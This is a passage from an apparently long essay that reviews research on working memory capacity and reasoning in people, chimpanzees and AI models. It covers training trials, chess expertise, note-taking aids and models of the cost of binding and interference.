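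Lee and Engle (2026), in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, cite several studies in which the link between capacity and fluid intelligence largely disappears once attention control is taken into account. They acknowledge other studies in which storage predicts reasoning and attention control doesn't, but argue that those studies measured attention too narrowly, or measured storage with tasks that also require attention control. Chuderski, one of their opponents, has a similar complaint about measurement, noting that many attention tests are unreliable and that their correlation with intelligence comes largely from one test, in which people must look away from a sudden flash.

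On the third view, the important ability is forming temporary bindings and combining them into relations. Oberauer, Süß and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Which Working Memory Functions Predict Intelligence* by measuring relating separately from storing. They gave 135 students in Mannheim conventional storage tasks, in which the students memorised a list, did something unrelated for five seconds, then recalled the list. The students also did relational tasks. In one, nine words filled a three-by-three grid, and every two seconds a new word replaced one of them. Students had to press a key whenever three words in a row, column or diagonal rhymed. In another, they watched aeroplanes cross a screen and intervened to prevent collisions. Each relational task had two versions, one in which students had to remember some of the material and one in which everything stayed in view.

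The latent correlation with reasoning was 0.94 for the relational tasks and 0.81 for the storage tasks, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Versions of the relational tasks that required no storage still reached 0.88. When Oberauer and colleagues used both kinds of task together to predict reasoning, only the relational tasks made a significant contribution. The speed of switching between tasks, which they took as one sign of attention control, predicted little. A reviewer objected that the relational tasks were just reasoning tests. The researchers replied that noticing three rhymes involves no inference, which is true but doesn't explain why noticing rhymes predicts reasoning so well.

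Nobody had to relate more than a few things in these tasks, so they do not show that good reasoners can relate more things at once. Chuderski describes experiments that simplified a reasoning problem step by step. When people had to combine statements such as "A > B" and "C < B" into a single order, their performance correlated with fluid intelligence at 0.55. The correlation was 0.58 when they only had to recognise which pair they had just seen, "A > B" or "A < B", and still 0.46 when they compared strings such as "A/B" and "A\B". It vanished only when the symbols had no sign between them. A single binding was apparently enough to separate better reasoners from worse ones. Chuderski concludes that people may differ in how reliably they maintain simple relations, not just in the most complex relation they can manage. In that case, raising the maximum from four variables to eight would improve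 something other than what makes one person reason better than another.

A recent experiment weakly supports the same conclusion. Li and Birney (2026), in *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together*, had 146 people look for rows or columns of numbers that ended in the same digit, in ascending digits or in three different digits. Halford's theory classes these rules as unary, binary and ternary. Accuracy fell from 81 per cent to 67 and then 62. People with higher fluid intelligence did better overall, but their accuracy fell just as much as everyone else's when the relations became more complex, and they coped no better with added distractions. Li and Birney conclude that relational integration and attention control matter to fluid intelligence together but not alone. However, the distractions lowered accuracy by only about five per cent, which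 may have been too little to reveal a difference. Other researchers used a puzzle in which complexity had a larger effect, and found that the performance of people with higher fluid intelligence fell less as complexity increased.

Hagemann and colleagues tested whether working memory affects reasoning by interfering with it. They randomly assigned 60 students to four groups, all of which solved Raven's matrices to the beat of a metronome. One group called out random digits with the beat, which takes constant attention. A second counted from one to four repeatedly, a third pressed four keys in a fixed order, and a fourth did nothing extra. Only calling out random digits lowered scores, and it explained 15 per cent of the variance in them. When another 60 students did the same extra tasks during three working memory tests, the tasks explained 32 to 48 per cent of the variance in scores.

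So tying up working memory makes people worse at reasoning, but it harms reasoning less than it harms working memory itself, which suggests that the two are not the same thing. The counting was meant to occupy verbal storage and the key-pressing visual storage. Neither affected performance on the matrices, so the experiment supports a role for attention more than one for storage. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only 15 students. The experiment also tested only reduced capacity, and a solver who fails with two chunks free instead of four might still gain little from having eight.

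### Did a larger capacity make humans intelligent?

Species differ from one another much more than people do, and some researchers think capacity explains the differences between species. Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi make the broadest case for this in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). Most theories of human uniqueness credit a special ability, such as grammar, understanding other minds or reasoning about abstract relations. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that the evidence for such abilities is confounded, because an animal that can process less information will fail a test of grammar or abstraction whether or not it has the special ability. They propose that evolution increased a general capacity to process information and share it among memory, attention and learning, and that this increase produced what look like new kinds of ability.

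Nested sequences show how that could happen. To close the brackets in ( [ ] ) correctly, a solver must remember the round bracket while closing the square one. Each further level of nesting adds another bracket to remember. A solver who can remember only two open brackets could close these but would fail at ( [ { } ] ), and might never discover that the same rule applies at any depth. In experiments by Stephen Ferrigno, Samuel Cheyette, Piantadosi and Cantlon (2020), children aged three to five and adults from the United States and the Bolivian Amazon learned some bracket sequences and then spontaneously arranged new ones in nested order. Rhesus monkeys did so only after extra training, but no amount of training should have been enough if nesting were a uniquely human ability.

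Some researchers dispute that the difference is one of degree. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that other animals respond to perceptible relations, such as two objects looking the same, but do not reason about relations between relations. The monkeys' success is evidence against a strict division in nesting, but it doesn't settle whether there is one in analogy or causal reasoning.

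The capacity that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe is also much broader than working memory. It includes learning and the exchange of information between mental systems, so their argument could be right even if a larger working memory contributed only a small part of the change.

The anthropologist Dwight Read made the narrower claim in 2008 that chimpanzees can work with only two or at most three concepts at a time. One of his main arguments is based on nut-cracking, in which a chimpanzee has to relate a nut, a stone anvil and a stone hammer. Roughly a quarter of chimpanzees in nut-cracking communities never learn to do it, and Read infers that these animals can manage only two things at a time. Frederick Coolidge and Thomas Wynn also put apes at about two or three items. In their enhanced working memory hypothesis, they propose that a genetic change in the human lineage, after it had separated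 from that of the Neanderthals, slightly increased working memory and made modern planning and invention possible. They look for its effects in archaeological finds such as traps, which require someone to plan for an event that will happen while they are away, and an ivory figure about 40,000 years old that combines a human body with a lion's head.

Behaviour of this kind is a poor measure of working memory capacity. A chimpanzee can put the nut on the anvil before picking up the hammer. This is segmentation in Halford's sense, and it may never require relating three things at once. An animal can also fail to learn because it lacked practice or a good model to copy. However, Tetsuro Matsuzawa has seen chimpanzees in Guinea level an anvil with another stone, which adds a fourth object. The archaeological argument is weaker still, because nobody can test the memory of extinct people, and traps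 and carvings also depend on inherited techniques and on having enough people to pass them on.

### The chimpanzees that remembered numbers

Direct tests of memory fit poorly with a limit of two or three items. At Kyoto University, Matsuzawa taught a chimpanzee called Ai to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In a version that Nobuyuki Kawai and Matsuzawa published in 2000, white squares covered the remaining numerals as soon as Ai touched the first, so she had to remember their positions. She was right on more than 90 per cent of trials with four numerals and about 65 per cent with five.

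Ai's son Ayumu became far better known. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Matsuzawa showed five numerals for as little as 210 milliseconds, too briefly to look around the screen, before covering them with squares. Ayumu touched the squares in the right order about 80 per cent of the time, however short the display. University students did about as well at 650 milliseconds, but dropped to around 40 per cent at 210. Inoue and Matsuzawa suggested that young chimpanzees might have something like a photographic memory.

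But Ayumu had practised for years and the students had not. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) gave two people extended practice, after which they matched Ayumu. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) trained two students who did substantially better than him. So there is no good evidence that chimpanzees have a better memory than people, but anyone who thinks that chimpanzees can hold only two or three items still has to explain Ayumu's scores. Long practice may have let him treat several positions as one familiar shape, a kind of chunking. In 2019, Christoph Völter and colleagues gave 13 zoo chimpanzees a search task that relied less on such expertise. The animals had to remember which containers they had already emptied, with 15 seconds between choices. They updated their memory as they went, and distraction during the delay made them perform worse, much as it does people.

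If Ayumu really did hold five numerals and their positions in memory, then holding as much as a person does was not enough to let him reason like one. That would fit the Mannheim results, in which the ability to relate items predicted reasoning even when there was nothing to store. But one intensively trained animal is weak evidence for this, and the task measured only memory for places.

### From twofold to a hundredfold

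The step from apes to humans is poor evidence for the size of E, because we can't separate the effect of working memory from those of other changes. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and people also have a longer childhood, speech and knowledge that accumulates over generations. If a rise from two or three chunks to four brought language, mathematics and science, then E would be enormous, and another doubling might do as much again. But most of these achievements are recent. People living 10,000 years ago had no writing or algebra, and there is no sign that their working memories were smaller than ours, so what people can solve improved vastly with little or no change in capacity.

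Comparisons between people involve fewer such differences but cover a very narrow range. Suppose that spans average four chunks with a standard deviation of one, and that the whole correlation of 0.76 reflects an effect of capacity on reasoning. Each extra chunk would then add 0.76 standard deviations of fluid intelligence, or about 11 IQ points. At that rate, increasing capacity to eight chunks would add about 46 points, and increasing it a hundredfold, to 400, would add about 4,500. The last figure is meaningless because IQ scores describe a person's standing among other people and have no interpretation so far outside the human range. Even the figure for eight chunks assumes that the relationship stays linear, which nobody has checked beyond six or seven.

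Comparisons between people and between species offer little evidence about the effect of running more lines of thought at once. People differ in how well they multitask, and Lee and Engle attribute most of that difference to control of attention. But if deliberate thought can serve only one process at a time, good multitaskers divide a single line of thought efficiently among tasks, and no known person or ape can run two at once.

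## Attempts to enlarge or work around the limit in people

Comparisons between people can't show what would happen if one person's working memory capacity changed. Psychologists have tried to enlarge that capacity through practice. People also get around the limit every day by learning larger chunks and writing things down, and experimenters can give or withhold such aids.

### Training with the n-back task

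In the n-back task, an updating task, a person decides whether each item in a series matches the one n steps earlier. Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues had young adults follow two series at once, one of spoken letters and one of squares appearing in different places on a screen. The task was adaptive, with n going up when participants did well and down when they made many mistakes, so it stayed close to the most they could manage. Participants practised for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days.

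*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi et al., 2008) reported that after training, the participants did better on tests of fluid intelligence, which looked nothing like the n-back task, and that those who had trained for longer gained more. Earlier training had produced little of this improvement on unpractised tasks, which is called transfer. If the result was right, people could improve their reasoning by increasing their working memory capacity, much as the forecasters suppose an AI system could.

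However, the comparison group did nothing except take the tests twice. People who have spent weeks on a demanding programme may expect to do better and try harder, and this comparison can't rule that out. David Moody (2009) also pointed out that the groups that improved had ten minutes for a test that normally takes 45, so many of their members would not have reached the hardest problems.

Later researchers therefore added active control groups, which spend as much time on some other demanding task. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013), Todd Thompson and colleagues gave one group 20 sessions of the n-back task while another practised keeping track of moving objects. Both groups became much better at what they practised and were still better six months later. But neither improved more than an untrained group on fluid intelligence, or even on other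 working memory tasks. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports similar results after six weeks of online training. Scores on several intelligence tests rose about as much in people who had not trained as in those who had, probably because everyone was taking the tests for the second time.

*Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Hagemann and colleagues summarise the effects as follows, in standard deviations of improvement over the control group.

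| What researchers tested after training | Average effect | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| The practised task or one very like it (active controls) | about 0.8 | 14% |
| Other working memory tasks (near transfer) | about 0.3 | 2% |
| Reasoning, vocabulary, reading and arithmetic (far transfer) | under 0.1 | under 1% |

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be 1.5 IQ points. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme also found that the programmes that improved working memory most did not produce more far transfer than the others. If better memory improved reasoning, they should have produced more.

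The type of control group explains much of the disagreement between reviews. Jacky Au and colleagues (2015) pooled 20 studies of n-back training and found a gain in fluid intelligence of three or four IQ points. Michael Dougherty and colleagues (2016) separated those studies by control group and found that the evidence for a gain came from studies with passive controls, while those with active controls favoured no effect. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* describes a review by Giovanni Sala and colleagues (2019) that combined several meta-analyses, covering healthy people of different ages and children with learning disabilities. After adjusting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, Sala and colleagues estimated that far transfer was zero.

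Even near transfer may be narrower than the average of 0.3 suggests. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Working memory workout*, Anna Soveri and colleagues found that people who practised one n-back task improved greatly on other n-back tasks, but only slightly on other kinds of working memory test.

*Training Working Memory for Two Years* largely answers the objection that a few weeks of training is too little to change an ability as stable as intelligence. The researchers paid participants to train for 40 hours over two years. The participants' working memory scores improved substantially, but a latent variable for fluid intelligence rose by only 0.08 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero.

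Perhaps capacity affects reasoning less than the correlations suggest. If the whole correlation of 0.76 came from capacity's effect on reasoning, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in capacity would raise fluid intelligence by about 0.23 standard deviations, or more than three IQ points, and a meta-analysis of this size should detect that. But perhaps the training never increased capacity. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* raises the possibility that people improve by developing strategies that work only for certain tasks. In a three-back task, for instance, they could divide the letters into groups of three and compare each group with the one before. In that case, we can learn from the trials how hard it is to enlarge working memory, but little about what a larger one would do.

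### A school trial that found gains

Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, did find transfer, in a larger and longer trial than most. The trial included 572 first graders, aged six to seven, in 31 classes in Mainz, Germany. The researchers randomly chose 15 classes for training and compared them with other classes in the same schools. For five weeks, the training classes spent one lesson a day on Cogmed, a commercial program that makes its memory tasks harder as children improve. The other classes had their usual lessons, mostly mathematics and German. The staff who tested the children did not know which classes had trained.

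The effects below are again in standard deviations. An asterisk marks those that were statistically significant before any correction for the number of tests.

| | 4–5 weeks after training | 6 months | 12–13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual working memory | 0.40–0.46* | 0.40–0.46* | 0.40–0.46* |
| Geometry | 0.17 | 0.24* | 0.38* |
| Raven's matrices | none significant | 0.24* | 0.24* |
| Arithmetic | none significant | none significant | none significant |

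A year after training, the children were also better at holding back a habitual response. Their reading had improved too, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Three years after training, they were about 16 percentage points more likely than untrained children to enter a Gymnasium, the academic type of secondary school. That is a large difference, about half the gap between untrained children whose mothers had degrees, 86 per cent of whom went to a Gymnasium, and other untrained children, 54 per cent of whom did.

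The trial avoided several common weaknesses. It was randomised, few children dropped out during the first year, and the children thought of the training as ordinary schoolwork. They also missed 25 lessons for it, so the gains are on top of whatever those lessons would have taught them. But the control classes had regular lessons rather than a placebo, so the trained classes also differed in having computers, a research assistant in the room and a change from routine. Since each class usually stayed with one teacher for four years, small changes in behaviour could have spread and lasted. Berger and colleagues think these influences were probably minor but can't rule them out. The result for Raven's matrices was also no longer significant under their most conservative correction for multiple tests, and they knew which secondary school a child attended for only 393 of them.

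The timing fits less well with a direct effect of capacity on reasoning. Working memory had improved within weeks, but performance on the matrices had not. If the children could reason better just because they could hold more in mind, they should have done so on the first test. Berger and colleagues suggest that working memory helps children learn other skills, which takes time. They estimate that improved working memory accounts for half to two thirds of the later gains in geometry, reading and the matrices, but their analysis can't fully separate memory from other effects of the training, such as better concentration.

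Even at face value, a gain of 0.24 standard deviations is less than four IQ points. The correlation between capacity and fluid intelligence would predict a slightly larger gain from the improvement in visual working memory, so the result does not suggest that small increases in capacity produce disproportionately large gains in reasoning. *Effectiveness of executive function interventions in typically developing preschool children* (2026), a meta-analysis of programmes that train working memory and related skills, also reports only small effects in young children, though many of the programmes were brief and the studies small.

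### Eighty digits and six letters

Practice can greatly increase how much people remember without increasing their capacity. In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student, SF, who began with an ordinary span of seven digits. SF listened to random digits, one per second, and repeated them back. The next list was one digit longer if he was correct and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. After practicing for about an hour a day, several days a week, for more than a year and a half, he could repeat 79 digits.

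SF was a keen runner, and he had started to turn digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as three minutes and 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. He turned digits that made no sensible time into ages or dates. He learned to combine three or four of these groups into a larger group, and later to combine the larger groups. He never had to deal with more than about four groups at any level. Four groups of four digits make 16, and four sets of those make 64, so two or three layers of chunking were enough to explain most of his span.

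When Ericsson and colleagues switched him from digits to consonants, his span dropped to about six. He also did worse with digits when the sequences could not be read as running times. They concluded that his skill came from long-term knowledge and that his working memory had stayed the same size, even though his digit span had grown elevenfold.

Chess players show the same pattern in a task much closer to problem solving. In 1973, Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds. The master put about 16 pieces back in the right place, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner. In later experiments, masters had a slight advantage even on random boards, probably because some familiar arrangements occur by chance.

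Reingold and colleagues (2001) also traced experts' advantage to chess experience and found no sign that their memories were better in general. When players had to decide whether a king was in check on a small board, experts moved their eyes less and looked more often at the spaces between pieces. Apparently they could see an attack at a glance, while weaker players had to check one piece at a time. This resembles Halford's conceptual chunking, in which the chunk already includes the relations between the pieces.

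This helps players choose moves as well as remember positions. Fernand Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* describes a computer model of chess thinking with 150,000 chunks, roughly what a grandmaster might know. Of the moves it considered, 23 per cent came from chunks, 62 per cent from templates, which are larger patterns with slots for details that vary, and 15 per cent from general rules. The model uses stored knowledge to select which moves to examine, and a player who examines few moves needs less working memory.

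Chess skill does not seem to depend on an unusually large memory span. *Science of Chess* (2024) describes a 2006 experiment in which Josef Unterrainer and colleagues compared 25 chess players of widely varying strength with non-players. The two groups scored similarly on digit span, memory for the positions of blocks, and Raven's matrices. The players did better at planning moves in a puzzle with coloured balls on pegs, but on the hardest problems they also spent about twice as long thinking before they started. Their advantage may therefore have come from patience or motivation rather than from holding more of the plan in mind.

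### Chess without a visible board

A chessboard is a form of external memory. In blindfold chess, players can't see the pieces, so they announce or type their moves and have to remember where every piece is. If memory storage limited how well grandmasters play, they should play much worse blindfolded.

Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, tested this with hundreds of serious games between the same 23 grandmasters. At tournaments in Monaco from 1993 to 1998, each pair of players had played one rapid game with a board and one blindfold game at about the same speed, in which they saw only an empty board on a screen. Chabris and Hearst added slow games that the players had played elsewhere, with about three minutes per move instead of less than 30 seconds. They then used a chess program to find blunders, generally defined as moves at least a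 pawn and a half worse than the program's choice. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, repeated the analysis with a stronger program and added the tournaments from 2002 to 2007.

| Blunders per 1,000 moves | Slow | Rapid | Blindfold | Increase without the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–98, Chabris and Hearst | 5.02 | 6.85 | 7.63 | 11% |
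| 1993–98, Jeremic and colleagues | – | 7.21 | 9.02 | 25% |
| 2002–07, Jeremic and colleagues | – | 5.84 | 8.42 | 44% |

Chabris and Hearst were surprised to find no reliable difference between rapid and blindfold games, but later figures make that result less surprising. The difference was clearly significant in the second set of tournaments, and in the first it was significant per move but not per game. Playing blindfold could harm play more than these figures show, because players may be more cautious when they can't see the board, and blindfold games were several moves shorter. This kind of computer analysis also misses small errors, and Gobet notes that top players often lose because such errors accumulate.

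Still, the grandmasters blundered in fewer than 1 per cent of their blindfold moves, in a task most people could not do at all. They had to keep track of up to 32 pieces, far more than four items. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013) reports that blindfold champions don't picture the pieces. One typical description is "I do not visualize real pieces but I know where they are." Some of the strongest masters even find seeing the board distracting when they think ahead.

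So a grandmaster would probably gain little from a larger working memory for the current position, because grandmasters already keep track of it mostly through long-term knowledge. The same increase might greatly help a beginner, who has no such knowledge. But the experiment leaves out the difficulty of imagining positions that might arise several moves later, which players face even with a board in front of them. A mind that could clearly hold many of these positions might play better than any grandmaster.

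The comparison between slow and rapid games also gives a rare clue about the effect of running more lines of thought at once. With six times as long to think, a player can examine more possible continuations one after another, roughly as a player with six parallel lines of thought could in the original time. The extra time increased the average number of moves between blunders from 146 to 199. If we treat the extra time as a sixfold increase in capacity, E is about 0.17, far below a proportional gain. Gobet argues that if looking ahead were the main source of chess skill, cutting the time so much should have made play worse than it did. Similarly, Gobet and Simon (1996) found in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* that a top grandmaster played only slightly worse against about half a dozen grandmasters at once than in ordinary tournament games.

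This is a rough estimate for one game and one crude measure, and grandmasters have exceptional knowledge to draw on. Extra lines of thought might be more useful on an unfamiliar problem, where nobody knows in advance which few possibilities are worth considering.

### Paper, displays and notation

Outside blindfold chess and psychology laboratories, people rarely have to rely on working memory alone. Psychologists call the use of notes and other aids to reduce mental work cognitive offloading. Evan Risko and Timothy Dunn (2015) asked people to remember lists of two to ten digits. Without notes, people did well on short lists and badly on long ones. Notes removed most of the difficulty of the long lists, and people who could choose whether to take notes sometimes wrote down even lists they could easily have remembered.

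People also use less of their capacity when they can look things up. In an experiment by Dana Ballard, Mary Hayhoe and Jeff Pelz (1995), participants copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. They could have memorised several blocks at a time, but they often looked at the pattern twice for a single block, apparently once for its colour and once for its position. Looking again took less effort than keeping even a few things in mind.

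External storage helps more when a calculation produces partial results. Graham Hitch (1978) read out addition problems such as 325 + 46 and found that people made more mistakes when they had to wait before writing down part of the answer. The effect is far larger for longer problems. Many people struggle to multiply two-digit numbers in their heads, but with enough paper they could multiply two 20-digit numbers, which takes 400 single-digit multiplications and a lot of adding, all of it easy.

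This huge gain from holding more supports the idea that some problems have a threshold, but it depends on having a method that divides the problem into easy steps. It also means that forecasters should compare an AI system that can hold a great deal with a person using a notebook, since people already have paper. The system's advantage over that person is much smaller than its advantage over someone working in their head. The remaining advantage is mainly speed, since finding and rereading a note takes seconds, and the ability to notice connections between notes that a person would never look at together.

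People can see all the information at once and still be unable to relate the pieces to each other. The participants in Halford's experiment failed on five-way interactions even though all the bars were in front of them. With pencil and paper, they could have done the subtractions one at a time and got the right answer without considering five factors together, provided they knew which subtractions to do.

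A better notation can help people find those steps. Malcolm Bauer and Philip Johnson-Laird (1993) gave people puzzles such as one in which Julia is in Atlanta or Raphael is in Tacoma, or both, and a second statement links Julia to someone else. Diagrams that laid out the possibilities raised the share of valid conclusions by nearly 30 percentage points and saved about 35 seconds per problem, while diagrams that only replaced the word "or" with a symbol made no difference. Both kinds stored the facts on the page, so storage alone can't explain the improvement. People who used the more successful diagrams also had part of the reasoning done for them.

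None of these methods shows what would happen if a person could relate more variables in a single step. Paper stores more information, but a person using it still relates only a few things at a time. Chunks and good diagrams reduce the number of things to relate, but only when someone has already found the right way to group them. Training is the most direct attempt to change the mind itself, but there is no good evidence that it has ever raised the limit of about four variables.

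## Theories of why the limit exists and what lifting it would cost

An AI system could do without the limit and lose almost nothing if the limit is an accident of how brains evolved. But if the limit comes from a tradeoff with something useful, such as the ability to apply old knowledge to new situations, an AI system that held or related more items at once would have to give up some of that ability too.

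### Did evolution set the limit too low?

Some people on internet forums argue that evolution left working memory capacity too low and that it would be easy to raise. The brain presumably has several copies of whatever structure holds a chunk, so growing more copies should let people hold more chunks. An obvious objection is that natural selection would already have made any easy change that made people much smarter. Proponents answer that a few chunks were enough for our ancestors' lives, and that modern life, where more would be very useful, is too recent to have changed our genes.

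The weak point is the assumption that more copies would be enough. If interference limits capacity, as Oberauer and colleagues think, extra storage would mostly add items to confuse with one another. Evolutionary evidence doesn't settle the matter either, because much about how working memory evolved is unknown. Carruthers (2014) notes in *Evolution of Working Memory* that researchers have done very little to compare it across species.

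The argument could also hold for AI even if it is wrong about evolution. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and a larger head makes birth more dangerous. Constraints like these may have kept the limit low in humans, but they wouldn't apply to a computer.

### The cost of relating more at once

Halford and colleagues proposed a cost that could apply to machines as well. In their model of a neural network, a vector, or list of numbers, represents each thing, and another vector represents the relation. To store the fact that John loves Mary, the network takes one number from each of the vectors for "loves", "John" and "Mary", multiplies the three together, and does this for every possible combination. Each product gets its own unit. The result is a tensor, and its rank is the number of vectors that went into it. A relation with k slots has k fillers plus the relation itself, so it needs a tensor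 of rank k + 1. If each vector has n numbers, that takes nᵏ⁺¹ units. For vectors of length 16, the numbers are:

| Slots in the relation | Rank of the tensor | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unary) | 2 | 256 |
| 2 (binary) | 3 | 4,096 |
| 3 (ternary) | 4 | 65,536 |
| 4 (quaternary) | 5 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 6 | 16,777,216 |

The time needed hardly grows. If all the units work in parallel, the network can fill in the missing part of a quaternary fact in at most seven steps, compared with five for a binary one. In return for the resources it uses, the network can store many facts in the same units and answer questions from any direction: who loves Mary, whom John loves, or how John and Mary are related.

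This arithmetic doesn't make four the maximum. Halford and colleagues call the limit soft because their simulated networks kept working after losing most of their units. A rank-5 tensor could still reliably tell stored facts from false ones with 93.75 per cent of its units deleted. The remaining 65,536 units were as many as a complete tensor for a ternary relation needs. A brain could therefore represent relations with more slots than it has the units to represent completely, but it would make more errors as the number of slots increased.

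A million units is very little for a computer, but going from four slots to five takes 16 times as many, and longer vectors make the increase steeper. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, a binary relation needs a billion units and a quaternary relation needs a million billion. On this model, faster hardware would raise arity only slowly.

Other designs avoid the tensor but have drawbacks. A network can bind each filler to its role separately, John to "lover" and Mary to "loved", and add up the results. A fact with four slots then takes only 64 units. But if the network adds the fact that Tom loves Wendy to the same units, it can no longer tell whether John loves Mary or Wendy. Each fact therefore needs its own units, and with enough facts this design can use more units than the tensor. Another design activates each role at the same moment as its filler, and each pair at a different moment. Only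 about five such moments fit into one cycle, enough for a relation and four fillers.

An ordinary computer can store a fact with ten slots as a list of ten entries, so Halford and colleagues went too far in concluding that the computational demand comes from processing relations, whatever the design. The tensor is demanding because it makes every combination available in one step. A machine that can look up entries one after another doesn't need all the combinations at once. Transformers don't build such tensors either, and their attention compares positions in pairs.

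### Generalising and telling things apart

Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue in *No Coincidence, George* that people can handle few things at once because the codes that help them generalise also interfere with one another. The title refers to George Miller, who suspected it was a coincidence that the limit of about seven also appeared when people identified tones or estimated the number of items in a display.

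Suppose coloured squares come in ten colours and ten positions. A brain could have a separate code for each of the 100 combinations, or one code for each colour and one for each position, 20 in all, and link them as needed. A third feature with ten values would raise those numbers to 1,000 and 30. Codes that combine like this are called compositional. They take less learning, and they work for combinations the person has never seen. But if two squares are red, both use the code for red, which makes it harder to keep track of which red square was where. Giving similar codes to similar colours, such as red and orange, also helps people generalise but makes the colours easier to confuse. Each additional item adds to the confusion.

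If this is right, extra storage alone wouldn't help an AI system that has learned to generalise. Frankland and colleagues see two remedies. One is practice, which can create a dedicated code for a frequent combination, as in chunking, but this is slow and doesn't help with new combinations. The other is to process fewer things at a time.

The trade-off is easier to judge with numbers. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, considered a system that sees n items and then a copy of one of them, and has to say which one it was. In their simplest version, the system treats everything within a certain distance of an item as equally similar to it and everything else as completely different. Let b be the share of all possible items that fall within this distance. The correct item always matches the copy, each of the others matches with probability b, and the system guesses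 among the matches. If possible items are spread evenly, its chance of being right is

p = [1 − (1 − b)ⁿ] ÷ (nb)

In the generalisation test, the system sees something new and must pick which of the n items is closest to it. With two items, the chance of success is 1/2 + b − b², which is highest when b is 0.5. If b is much smaller, the new thing usually matches neither item, and if b is much larger, it usually matches both. The table gives the chances of success for a broad code (b = 0.5) and a narrow one (b = 0.1).

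| Items | Identify, broad code | Identify, narrow code | Generalise, broad code | Generalise, narrow code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

If tested on every item, the system would identify np of them correctly. As n grows, this number levels off at 1/b, which is two items for the broad code and ten for the narrow one. A capacity of four therefore corresponds to a b of 0.25, and a capacity of eight to 0.125. Doubling capacity from four to eight would cause a real but not prohibitive loss in two-item generalisation, lowering the chance of success from 0.69 to 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5.

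With eight items, the narrow code is better at both tasks, because about four of the eight match under the broad code and the system can't choose between them. So a system that usually has to deal with many things at once should have a narrow code, even though it will generalise less well when there are only a few.

The size of the trade-off depends on the all-or-nothing measure of similarity. If similarity instead falls steadily with distance, a system with two items and a b of 0.5 identifies 85 per cent correctly and generalises correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for each under the all-or-nothing measure. If it could measure even tiny similarities exactly, it could do both almost perfectly. The trade-off therefore requires some imprecision. Nurisso and colleagues found signs of the trade-off in trained networks. They asked three small language models which of two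 people was born closer to a given year, and the models became less accurate as that year moved further from both birth dates. In a network trained on pictures of birds, giving more weight to judging how closely species were related made the network worse at identifying them.

The mathematics also leaves out the compositional codes central to Frankland and colleagues' argument. It treats each item as a single point, so it covers confusion between similar items but not errors about which colour goes with which shape.

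### Binding errors in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, do make errors of that kind. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All four could always tell whether there was a green circle among red ones, even when there were 50 red ones. When looking for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90 per cent of the time with five objects and much less often with more. People show the same pattern when they have to answer too quickly to check the objects one by one.

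The models also counted up to five objects well, about as many as people can take in at a glance, but their accuracy dropped sharply from six. They counted better when the objects all had different colours and shapes than when they were identical, which suggests that similarity was part of the problem. When the models described scenes, they made the most errors if many objects shared features. For instance, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could report a yellow X. Splitting a picture into several images helped, raising GPT-4v's accuracy at naming all the objects' features in one task from 85 to 100 per cent.

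Campbell and colleagues infer that the models use compositional codes, because a separate code for every combination would not cause such mix-ups. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examined the codes directly in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL. The similarities between its codes for coloured letters correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from compositional codes and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate ones. When the model searched for a letter, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared the letter's colour or shape.

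These results support the idea that shared codes interfere, but they don't show that the errors are unavoidable, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) offers another explanation for the errors in CLIP and similar models, which turn an image into one vector and a caption into another and compare the two. Shown a red car and a blue dog, these models often rate "a blue car and a red dog" almost as highly as the correct caption. Lo proved that vectors could keep such captions apart, then measured how far apart 18 models placed them. The distance was only about 25 to 35 per cent of the maximum that each model's way of grouping similar captions allowed.

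Lo attributes many binding errors to a lack of practice in training rather than to a trade-off with generalisation. During training, a model rarely sees a wrong caption that differs from the right one only in which colour goes with which object, so it gains almost nothing by learning to tell them apart. A model whose training included captions with the colours swapped came closest to the maximum.

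Lo did find a firmer limit for descriptions nested inside one another when a standard method packs them into a single vector. With two parts per level, each added level halves the difference that a swap makes. In simulations, vectors of 512 numbers could reliably handle two levels, and vectors of 65,536 numbers could handle five.

### Separate positions and separate steps

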